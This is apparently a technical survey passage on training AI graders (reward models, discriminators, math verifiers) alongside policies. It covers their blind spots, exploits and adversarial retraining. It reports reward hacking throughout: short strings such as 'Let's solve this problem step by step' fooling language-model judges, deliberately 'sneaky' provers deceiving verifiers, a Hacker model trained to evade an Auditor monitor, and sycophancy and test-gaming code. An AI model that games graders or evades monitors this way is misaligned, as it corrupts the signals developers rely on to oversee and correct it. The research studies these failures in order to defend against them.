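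### An exploit that every stored grader misses

Now give the policy a third exploit, C, that scores 1 with every grader in the pool. If the graders have weights wᵢ that sum to 1, its average score is

Σᵢ wᵢ · 1 = 1,

whatever the weights are. The lowest score is also 1. No way of choosing among the stored graders can lower it, because none of them has the missing information.

The pool can even steer the policy toward C. Suppose the starting policy gives good answers 97% of the time and each exploit 1% of the time, and training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The trained policy's probability for each output is then proportional to the output's starting probability times exp(score/β).

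| Grader | Good answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only, which catches A | 47% | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| Average of one that catches A and one that catches B | 64% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36% |

The pool reduces the total share of exploits from 53% to 36%, but C becomes more common because A and B no longer compete with it. Baldo and colleagues found a similar effect when they retrained on known exploits. Lowering C's score requires a new grader trained on examples of C that someone has recognized as bad.

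## Blind spots that remain after training has settled

With a penalty on the grader's slope, the small game settles at θ = ψ = 0, where the grader gives every output the same score. Training has succeeded by every measure of stability, but a new policy trained against the frozen grader stays wherever it starts, because a constant score can't guide or restrain it.

### The flat grader

Real runs stop slightly before the resting point, so some slope remains. With γ = 0.2, τ = 1, the policy starting at 1 and the grader starting flat, the slope peaks at about 0.0016 after ten cycles and is about −0.0011 half a cycle later. A grader frozen at the peak would bring a new policy from 5 to the good output in about 3,200 units of time, but one frozen half a cycle later would push the same policy away from that output. Under GRPO, which divides out the size of the slope, the new policy would move at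 full speed in whichever direction the slope had when training stopped.

Removing the penalty would not improve the grader. The slope would swing between −1 and 1 forever, and its sign when frozen would still be arbitrary. The linear grader fails because it has too little capacity. A straight line cannot peak at 0, so no value of ψ penalizes bad outputs on both sides. The curved score −ψx² from the earlier example can, although a strong R₂ penalty makes it much weaker.

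The source of the labels matters in richer games too. With the original GAN loss, the best discriminator gives an output x the score

P_real(x) / [P_real(x) + P_policy(x)],

which is 1/2 wherever the policy matches the real data. If neither the data nor the policy ever includes x, the formula is 0/0, and training places no condition on the score. Bad outputs that the policy has stopped producing fall into this region. Their scores depend on what remains from earlier training and on how the network happens to generalize.

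Labels that rate quality directly can keep the grader's score useful after the policy settles. Suppose the policy has settled at θ = 0, its outputs scatter around 0, and labelers rate each output x at −x²/2. Fitting a grader with the score −ψx² to these labels then gives exactly ψ = 1/2, because the outputs still differ in quality. A linear grader fitted to the same labels would again be flat.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that flat graders also appear in equilibria of much larger games. Suppose the discriminator has p parameters and gives scores between 0 and 1, and a generator can learn to output almost any single image. Then some mixture of generators forms an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that scores everything 1/2, meaning that neither side can improve its objective by more than ε by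 changing alone. The mixture has on the order of p/ε² generators, up to a logarithmic factor, and one larger network can replace the whole mixture.

The theorem makes no assumption about the real data. It shows that such an equilibrium exists, but Arora and colleagues point out that backpropagation may not find it easily. The same game may also have equilibria whose graders are not flat.

### How few images can satisfy every grader

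The same paper asks what a developer can conclude when no discriminator of a given size can tell the generator's images from real ones. For two distributions μ and ν, let

d(μ, ν) = max |E_μ D(x) − E_ν D(x)|,

where the maximum is over all graders D with p parameters. This is the largest gap in average score that any of them can find. Now draw m images at random from the real distribution μ, and let a policy output only those images, each equally often. If

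m ≥ c p log(Lp/ε) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no grader with p parameters finds a gap larger than ε. Here L limits how fast the score changes with the grader's parameters, and c is a constant that does not depend on the data.

The proof works by counting graders. For any one grader, the chance that the average score over m random images differs from the average over all real images by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). The number of noticeably different graders grows exponentially with p, so m has to grow roughly in proportion to p if all their averages are likely to be this close at once.

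In a simplified case where 1,000 bits describe a grader completely, there are 2^1000 possible graders. With 99% probability, a random set of about 35,000 images comes within 0.1 of a perfect result on every one of them, and a set of 140,000 comes within 0.05. A policy that can produce only 35,000 faces therefore scores nearly perfectly on all of these graders, even though human faces vary almost without limit.

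Showing the grader more real images doesn't help, because its number of parameters sets the limit. A stricter distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, would detect the missing images, but Arora and colleagues proved that estimating it in high dimensions takes an impractical number of samples. Even two sets of samples from the same distribution can appear far apart.

Lack of variety is also a blind spot of the grader. It isn't an exploit in the sense used so far, because every image in the small set is good. Freezing the grader makes the problem worse. A frozen grader scores outputs one at a time, so a policy maximizes its average score by repeating the output that scores highest, and only retraining the grader would lower that output's score.

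### Repeated faces and missing people

The theorem allows this failure but does not show that it happens. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for it using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and a sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones has a good chance of containing a duplicate. They generated a batch of images, used a program to pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

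Batches of about 400 faces generated by DCGAN contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that DCGAN could produce fewer than 400² = 160,000 distinct faces, while its training set had more than 200,000 images. The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so the generator had not simply memorized the data. A different design, which also trains an encoder, needed batches of 1,000 for duplicates to appear as often. On CIFAR-10, the best generator then available repeated cars and frogs in batches of only 50.

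The test can mislead if a generator produces one image very often but its other images are highly varied. Arora and Zhang reply that this unevenness is itself a failure.

Arora and colleagues proposed training a mixture of several generators and discriminators, and reported that it stabilized training. With five of each, the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with five times the parameters reached 7.34. But when Arora and Zhang tested a mixture of three on faces, duplicates appeared in batches of about 400, as they had without the mixture. The two tests used different datasets and numbers of components, so the comparison is loose, but the method improved training and image quality without any visible gain in variety.

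In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for objects missing from generated images. They compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. A generator of church photographs produced too few people, cars and fences, leaving them out of the scene rather than drawing them badly. When the researchers had the generator's later layers reconstruct a real photograph as closely as possible, large human figures disappeared.

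A single score measures how closely the objects in generated images match those in real ones, with lower scores meaning a closer match. For bedrooms it was 428.4 with WGAN-GP, 85.2 with Progressive GAN and 22.6 with StyleGAN. WGAN-GP has a gradient penalty and a reputation for stable training, yet it had the largest omissions. The three models differ in many other ways, so the penalty may not be the cause. A church without people is a plausible photograph, so a grader that judges images one at a time is unlikely to mark it down, even if the generator left the people out because they were hard to draw.

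### A good teacher that measures badly

If the grader of a Wasserstein GAN reached its best response, its scores would give the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, and developers could use them to measure quality.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested this with two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They calculated the exact distance between the sets, 41.21, and trained a WGAN-GP critic for 300,000 updates to separate them. They divided the critic's gap by the steepest slope they found, to correct for violations of the slope limit, and got an estimate about a tenth of the true distance. Changing the learning rate, batch size, network or penalty strength did not fix this.

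This task was easier than co-training because the images never changed. In an ordinary run, the generator changes after at most about ten critic updates. The result also casts doubt on an assumption behind the theorems on two learning speeds, that a fast grader stays close to its best response. Here the critic was still far from its best response after 300,000 updates on fixed images. A small two-dimensional problem gave a similar result, with the true distance 6.9 times the estimate at the end of training.

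A more accurate distance estimate did not produce a better policy. Another training method estimated the distance between small batches of images very accurately but generated blurry faces, while WGAN-GP's looked realistic. This is partly because the distance between batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the full distributions. With n samples in d dimensions, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it at d = 20 takes about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that WGAN-GP owes its success to regularizing the critic or to well-chosen settings, not to minimizing the intended distance.

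A critic can therefore provide useful gradients during training even if its score doesn't mean what it should in theory. That is enough for someone who wants only the policy, but anyone who wants to keep the critic as a measure of quality would need to check separately what its scores measure.

### Graders that learn the background

A grader can also settle on a feature that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose each output in the small game has a background x₂ that the policy cannot control. It is 0 in the good examples and 1 in all the policy's outputs. With the score −ψ₁x₁ − ψ₂x₂ and a penalty of strength γ on both slopes, the grader follows

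dψ₁/dt = τ(θ − γψ₁), dψ₂/dt = τ(1 − γψ₂).

The policy and grader converge to θ = 0, ψ₁ = 0 and ψ₂ = 1/γ. With γ = 0.2, the final grader has a slope of 5 on the background and 0 on the task. A larger penalty γ reduces the background slope but doesn't shift any weight to the task.

In this linear game, the background lowers the policy's score by the same 5 points whatever the policy does, so the policy can still learn the task. With the usual reward-model loss, the grader would learn about the task roughly 75 times more slowly, because the gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.5 when the margin is zero but only 0.007 when the background alone supplies a margin of 5 points.

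Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this problem in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. Early in training, the discriminator can distinguish the robot from the expert by the robot's clumsy behavior. As the robot improves, its behavior gives less information, so the discriminator relies more on irrelevant details, such as the positions of other objects, and its reward stops indicating how to do the task. The grader therefore gets worse as the policy improves, even if the policy isn't exploiting it.

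One remedy uses two sets of images that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first frames of the expert's and the robot's episodes, before either has acted. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, so that the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart. Robots trained this way reached the expert's level on four tasks, including stacking and insertion. With otherwise identical training that left out these sets, robots did worse on every task and failed at insertion.

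Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularization cannot solve the problem. If an irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one, strong regularization may even favor it, so developers have to supply information about what is irrelevant. *SeMAIL* (2023) reports a later example in which the expert and a simulated cheetah ran in front of different video backgrounds. A discriminator whose input included the backgrounds scored the cheetah's behavior near zero, which gave the policy almost no useful signal. When the input was only the cheetah's body, the scores were close to 0.5.

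### Strings that pass as solutions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a blind spot in a language-model judge when a training run collapsed. Their policy answered questions, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

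They then gave ten such empty responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA3, 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| LLaMA3, 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Omni-Judge (specialized verifier) | 19.6% | 54.1% |
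| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

With the larger Qwen model as judge, a policy that solves 40% of these problems could raise its average reward to about 70% by answering every question with "Let's solve this problem step by step." A stronger policy would still gain by giving that answer to the problems it cannot solve. In both model families, the larger judge was easier to fool, so this blind spot does not come from a lack of capacity. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgments, did not reliably help.

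These judges were fixed rather than trained alongside a policy, so the results show how simple a blind spot can be in a capable grader, but not whether co-training would have removed it. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, repeated retraining on the policy's outputs reduced exploitation but did not end it.

### Attacks on Go programs

Researchers have tested Go programs by freezing the trained system and training a new attacker against it, which most co-training studies don't do. These programs are self-play agents rather than graders, so an attacker has to win the game instead of raising a learned score. But in self-play, as in co-training, each side adapts to the other, and idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

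Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights or compute gradients through them. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

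The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A second attacker, trained against the protected version, exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

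Training this cyclic attack took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attack won 95.7% of games against the protected version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unprotected version, it won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The attacker loses to human amateurs. A human expert on the team learned the attack from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

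KataGo's value network, which estimates its chance of winning, is the component most like a grader. In the games KataGo lost, the network typically predicted victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The attackers trained on game results rather than this estimate, so the experiment does not measure how a policy would exploit the estimate as a reward.

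KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attack soon stopped working, but the attacker, after further training, won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others more thoroughly.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
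|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | trick with a two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

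The nine-round defense most resembles co-training. In each round, the researchers trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new defender. A new attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender by finding another way to build a ring. This attacker had no access to the intermediate defenders and trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute. Forgetting does not explain the losses, because the defender's training data still contained games from every round and it could beat all the attackers it had trained against, including the earliest ones.

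The defense gave some protection. When the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker won only 4% of games, and further training no longer helped it. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. The defender had learned to handle the particular rings in its training data but not rings in general, which human beginners learn easily.

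### Small gradients and weak attacks

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a system is robust, because the attack may be weak. In image classifiers, a common reason for this weakness is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that a defense causes gradient masking if its gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. These inputs still exist, but an attack that follows the gradients doesn't find them.

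Gradients can be missing or wrong because part of the calculation is not differentiable, or misleading because the defense adds randomness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also lists gradients that are too small or too large to use. Small gradients matter most here, since several stabilizing tools are designed to keep the grader's gradients small.

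If the earlier grader's score is flat except for its bonus for outputs above 50, an attacker that starts at 0 and follows the slope never finds the bonus. An attacker that tries ten random outputs between −100 and 100 finds it with 94% probability. Shrinking the whole score also makes exploits harder to reach by following the slope. If the developers divide every score by a million, a policy that follows the slope needs a million times as many steps to reach the same exploit, but best-of-n sampling and GRPO are unaffected by the change.

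Reinforcement learning needs only the grader's scores, so it can find exploits without gradients from the grader. But the policy has to produce an exploit before it can learn from it. A policy that produces an exploit once in a million responses has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once in 100,000 samples. A grader may therefore go unexploited through a long run with one policy but be exploited quickly by another that produces the exploit more often.

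A useful check is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. Gradient-based attacks have more information, so if they do worse, the gradients are probably misleading. Such checks are not conclusive, however. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defense whose apparent robustness came mainly from masked gradients, which a popular list of five warning signs failed to detect.

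*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows how randomness can hinder an attack. The defense changed its input at random each time, and its loss surface was so spiky that simple gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. When the evaluators fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother. Continual co-training may similarly make the grader harder to exploit, because the policy's score keeps changing. Freezing the grader removes that difficulty for the attacker, as fixing the random choices did.

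### Separating the causes

None of this proves that stabilization creates blind spots. The graders may have been too small, had too little data, or faced too few attacks in training, and may have had the same weaknesses without any stabilizing tool. Two results support this explanation. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested had blind spots without any co-training to stabilize, and BigGAN's discriminator memorized its training images whether or not Brock and colleagues regularized it.

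Some of the studies can separate these explanations because they changed one factor and kept most of the others fixed.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zhang | size of the discriminator | variety grew with size, then leveled off |
| Żołna and colleagues | information about irrelevant features | the reward became useful again |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20,000 empty responses added to the judge's training data as negative examples | acceptance of empty responses fell to almost zero |
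| Tseng and colleagues | type of network | the ring attack still worked |
| Stanczuk and colleagues | penalty strength, with both sets of images fixed | the estimate stayed far too low |

The first result suggests that the discriminator's limited capacity causes the blind spots. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, as the theory suggests, although Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test. The results of Żołna, Zhao and their colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause, and the repaired judge kept its accuracy on ordinary answers. In Go, the comparison rules out convolutional networks as the cause, but self-play and deep learning in general remain possible causes.

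The Go experiments also suggest that training included too few attacks. In the nine-round defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so the defender trained against only a few kinds of ring. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that with much more training of this sort, exploiting KataGo would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

Stanczuk and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of stabilization. Their critic was inaccurate even when the images stayed fixed, so a moving policy cannot fully explain the error. Changing the penalty's strength did not correct it. But they measured how well the critic estimated a distance, not how easily a new generator could exploit it. Measuring a penalty's effect on robustness would require co-training several graders with the same network, data and number of updates, varying only the penalty, then freezing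 each grader and testing it against the same attackers with the same budget. Runs with no penalty may diverge, but comparing weak and strong penalties among the runs that settle would still show whether a stronger penalty makes a grader harder to exploit, easier to exploit, or neither.

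## Evidence that training against a policy makes graders harder to exploit

The defended Go programs still lost to new attackers, but several experiments with language models have produced graders that new policies take much longer to exploit. The researchers trained a model to find the grader's errors and then retrained the grader on those errors, which is called adversarial training. The strongest results come from reward models and verifiers of math solutions.

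### Searching for overrated answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that an ordinary policy is poor at finding exploits in a reward model. They trained one against a reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results. At most 3% of its answers were clear exploits, meaning they scored above average with the reward model but more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with a larger "gold" model. Many of its other answers were good but had minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

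Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find answers on which two reward models disagree. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ a second one, which in the simulated experiments differed only in the order of its training data. Let T(x) be the average R₁ score of the starting model's answers to the prompt x. The attacker's reward for an answer y is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

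and a much lower value otherwise. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 2 with R₁ and −2 with R₂ earns 22, while one that scores 2 with both earns −18. The attacker therefore looks for answers that R₁ likes and R₂ rates as terrible.

With this reward, 93% of attacks on the training prompts and all attacks on new prompts were clear exploits. Giving R₁ and R₂ equal weight cut the success rate to 16%. The method also worked on three leading reward models with up to 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that the attack was the worse answer in 79% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model. One model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation.

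### Two rounds of retraining

Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacks that scored above T(x) and whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting model's average. They paired each attack with an above-average answer from the starting model and assumed the attack was worse, so nobody had to label the pairs. This assumption is reasonable only when the disagreement is extreme, because the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among the attacks but only −0.05 among ordinary answers.

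They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They then trained ordinary policies against the final reward model. On real preference data, these policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model, according to two language-model judges and a separate reward model.

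Slower updates can't explain this gain, because every reward model started from scratch. The loss also didn't reward smoother scores. RRM, a rival method, adds randomly chosen answers from other prompts as negative examples. This also made training more stable, but less than Adv-RM did. Extra negative examples therefore seem to explain part of the gain, and searching for exploits adds to it. Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

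The test policies were new and had an ordinary objective, so the reward model's robustness extended beyond the attack used in training. But they started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as the attacker. The attack's failure after two rounds is weaker evidence, because an attacker that looks for disagreement between two reward models misses the errors they share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also report that accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a fixed test would have missed most of the improvement. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

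### Honest and deceptive provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained graders against deception. Their policy, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored them. They prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier in the first role and incorrect ones that did so in the second.

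In the main experiment, a solution's reward depended on how its verifier score compared with the average for that problem and role. Solutions at or below the average received −1. When a solution scored 2 points above the average, the helpful prover received 2 if it was correct and −2 if it was incorrect, and the sneaky prover received the reverse.

In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and all previous rounds, then trained a prover against it. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, and the verifier always received the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of training. Only the mixture of solutions changed, so neither slower updates nor additional training could explain any increase in later verifiers' robustness.

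To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifiers from each round. One attack used the main experiment's reward, another penalized every correct solution by a fixed amount, and the third rewarded only a high verifier score. The attacks generally took more steps to succeed against later verifiers. Two of them could exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute until round 4. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on the versions after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps.

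The verifiers also became better at choosing a correct solution from a set in which half were correct. However, each verifier chose among solutions from its own round's helpful prover, so part of the improvement may come from solutions that were easier to check. The researchers tuned the mixture of old solutions partly to make robustness rise between rounds, but they tuned it for only one verifier size, and the larger verifier became robust with the same mixture.

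### The attacker affects what the labels teach

Accurate labels alone weren't enough to make the verifier harder to exploit. When Kirchner and colleagues used the fixed-penalty reward for the main training instead, with the same answer key, exploiting the verifier took fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could separate their solutions by style without learning to check the math.

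They also trained a prover, which had no assigned role, to maximize the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made the same attack take longer in later rounds, but only sometimes made the verifier more robust to the two attacks that rewarded deliberate deception. Testing only with the attack used in training would therefore have overstated the gain in robustness.

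The procedure depends on known answers, which label the verifier's data, determine both provers' rewards and show when an attack has succeeded. A solution with faulty reasoning and the right final answer counts as correct. Errors in the answer key could also matter more as the verifier improves. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of problems, and the sneaky prover can fool the verifier with a real error on another 2%. Half of its successful "incorrect" solutions could then be correct solutions that the key marks wrong. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some answers to their 100,000 machine-generated problems may be wrong, although they saw no significant effect on verifier accuracy.

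A smaller experiment in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed the same trend. It used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite another model's solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. All the models in the game restarted each round, and the sneaky version of the rewriting model needed more steps to produce convincing errors in the second round than in the first. The experiment had only two rounds, with the same kind of attack in both.

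### Repairing known exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares ways of using an attacker's outputs. The attacker, called the Hacker, is trained to score highly with a frozen reward model while avoiding detection by the Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal features. The Hacker trains against a moving average of the Auditor, and the Auditor also trains on past exploits it missed. After a warm-up phase, the Auditor updates only when the Hacker is evading it. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, using the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers.

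Another version retrains the reward model on the Hacker's outputs and trains the policy without the Auditor. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

| Grader for the new policy | Sycophantic answers | Code that games the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% |
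| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's outputs achieved 79% of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy and 64% of its reduction in gaming. It also did 4 to 5 points better than Adv-RM, which suggests that a stronger attacker helped. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* attributes the gap to Adv-RM's reliance on disagreement between reward models with the same biases. The Auditor was frozen while the new policy trained, so slow updates during that training cannot explain the Auditor's further advantage. But the stabilizers may have helped the Hacker find better examples, which would have improved the results in the last two rows.

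Labeled exploits can help even without further training. *HARVE* (2026) edits the last layer of a reward model, which turns a vector of internal features h into the score w·h. If exploits differ from good answers along a direction u of length 1, replacing w with

w − (w·u)u

makes the score ignore that direction. *HARVE* finds several such directions from a small set of good and exploitative answers. Across eight reward models, the edits improved robustness more than fine-tuning did. No learning rate is involved, so slowness can't explain the result. However, the test used fixed pairs, and a new policy could look for exploits in other directions.

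When the grader is a program, developers can repair the code directly. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) first moves the program to a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. One model then searches for ways to earn reward without completing the task, while another patches the program. This reduced successful attacks, including attacks that used knowledge of the grader, and mostly preserved legitimate solutions. Some patches can still reject valid solutions or change the task, so developers have to check for those errors.

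### Smoother graders and stabilized training

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared smoothing with training on attack examples in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. For smoothing, they slightly changed the token embeddings in the direction that most increased the reward model's loss, then trained it to give the right preference anyway. For attack examples, they altered real answers and penalized the reward model if an altered answer scored higher than the original. They then froze each 3-billion-parameter model and edited bad answers for up to 512 steps to try to make them outscore good ones. The table gives the share of successful attacks and the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

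| Training | Typos and moved words | Token swaps guided by the grader's gradients | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3%, 98 | 95.3%, 94 | 99.3%, 49 |
| Smoothing only | 89.0%, 148 | 92.7%, 123 | 98.0%, 66 |
| Gradient-guided swaps only | 73.7%, 226 | 68.3%, 258 | 97.0%, 76 |
| Smoothing and several kinds of example | 62.7%, 276 | 64.7%, 272 | 97.0%, 83 |

Smoothing helped a little, and attack examples helped much more. The plausible word swap attack, which no model was trained on, still succeeded at least 97% of the time, although it took more steps. The last row doesn't show the effect of smoothing alone, because that model was also trained on more kinds of attack examples.

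Tamber and colleagues also trained new policies against the ordinary reward model and larger versions of the combined one. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a language-model judge preferred policies trained against the medium-strength combined model in 46.3% of comparisons, and policies trained against the ordinary model in 42.6%. Policies trained against the combined models also stayed closer to the starting model. This could mean that they found fewer exploits or that they learned more slowly. Their better answers are only modest evidence that they found fewer exploits. The researchers did not train policies against the reward model with smoothing alone.

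*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* instead kept the attacker and removed stabilizers. The attacker inserts errors into correct math solutions, and the grader checks each step. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, and optimistic gradient updates stabilize their training. The researchers measured how accurately a 20-billion-parameter model solved problems with the grader's help.

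| Stabilizers | Solver accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 85.2% |
| Optimistic updates only | 80.9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 79.2% |
| Neither | 78.4% |

The stabilizers clearly improved the grader. But removing them also changed the attacker, so the graders learned from different errors. Helping a solver also doesn't show that a grader can resist a new attacker. The labels came from rules that compare the altered step with a reference solution, so the grader could learn any mistakes in those rules. A new policy trained with help from the full version reached 86.8% on a set of math problems, compared with 80.0% when the reward came only from checking the final answer. The researchers did not report the same test for the versions without stabilizers.

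### A matched freeze-and-attack comparison

Researchers could distinguish robustness from slowness by training four copies of the same grader, with or without a stabilizer and with or without labels on new exploits. In ordinary co-training, the stabilizer changes the policy and therefore the exploits that the grader sees. To avoid this, researchers can record a policy's outputs once and show them in the same order to the graders with and without the stabilizer. The graders without exploit labels would instead receive an equal number of new labels on ordinary answers.

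The graders should also change by the same total amount. Otherwise, a slow grader may do worse only because it has learned less. 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 have the same total learning rate as 100 updates at 0.1, so the slower grader could train on each recorded batch ten times to get the extra updates without new data. After each update, the researchers could measure the average size of the change in score on a fixed set of answers. They could then add up these changes for each grader and adjust the number of passes until the totals match.

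They would then freeze all four graders and train new policies against each, with the same number of samples and the same KL limit. These policies should start from different models, and at least one should be a deliberate attacker. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a prover given only instructions to defend wrong answers fooled an unchanged verifier in 6.1% of runs, and more strategic instructions raised this to 9.1%. The paper cautions that these rates don't cover provers that adapt to the verifier, as a newly trained attacker would.

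The budget must be large enough for some attacks to succeed. Tamber and colleagues warn that small budgets make graders look more robust than they are. The graders' scores should also be on the same scale, because a stabilizer that halves every score has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient.

The researchers should have the outputs judged by people or reliable answer checks that were not used to train the graders. They should record both the highest quality each policy reaches and how long it takes before quality falls, because a grader that gives every output the same score might never cause a decline but would also never improve the policy.

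Suppose all four graders produce the same peak quality, and these are the average numbers of policy steps before quality starts to fall.

| | No exploit labels | Exploit labels |
|---|---|---|
| No stabilizer | 300 | 900 |
| Stabilizer | 330 | 960 |

Exploit labels add 600 steps without the stabilizer and 630 with it, averaging 615. The stabilizer adds 30 steps without the labels and 60 with them, averaging 45. In this example, the labels account for nearly all of the gain in robustness, even if the stabilizer made the original training much smoother.

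| Neither | Stabilizer only | Labels only | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | neither makes the frozen grader more robust |
| 300 | 900 | 300 | 900 | the stabilizer improves the grader, even without new exploit labels |
| 300 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | the stabilizer helps the grader learn from the labels |
| 300 | 300 | 900 | 450 | the stabilizer weakens what the labels teach |

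The first pattern would support the slowness explanation if it appeared after stabilized co-training had run for thousands of steps without exploitation. The third could occur if smoothing extended each correction to similar answers, and the fourth if a strong penalty flattened the score too much. Each group would need several graders, because differences between training runs could otherwise look like any of these patterns. Repeating the experiment with live co-training would show whether the stabilizer also helps by changing which exploits the policy finds.

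### The closest published studies

None of these studies trained new policies against all four kinds of grader.

| Study | Compared different exploit data? | Compared stabilizers or smoothing? | Test of the frozen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | yes | no | new ordinary policies and repeated attacks |
| Kirchner and colleagues | yes, between rounds | no | new deceptive provers with three objectives |
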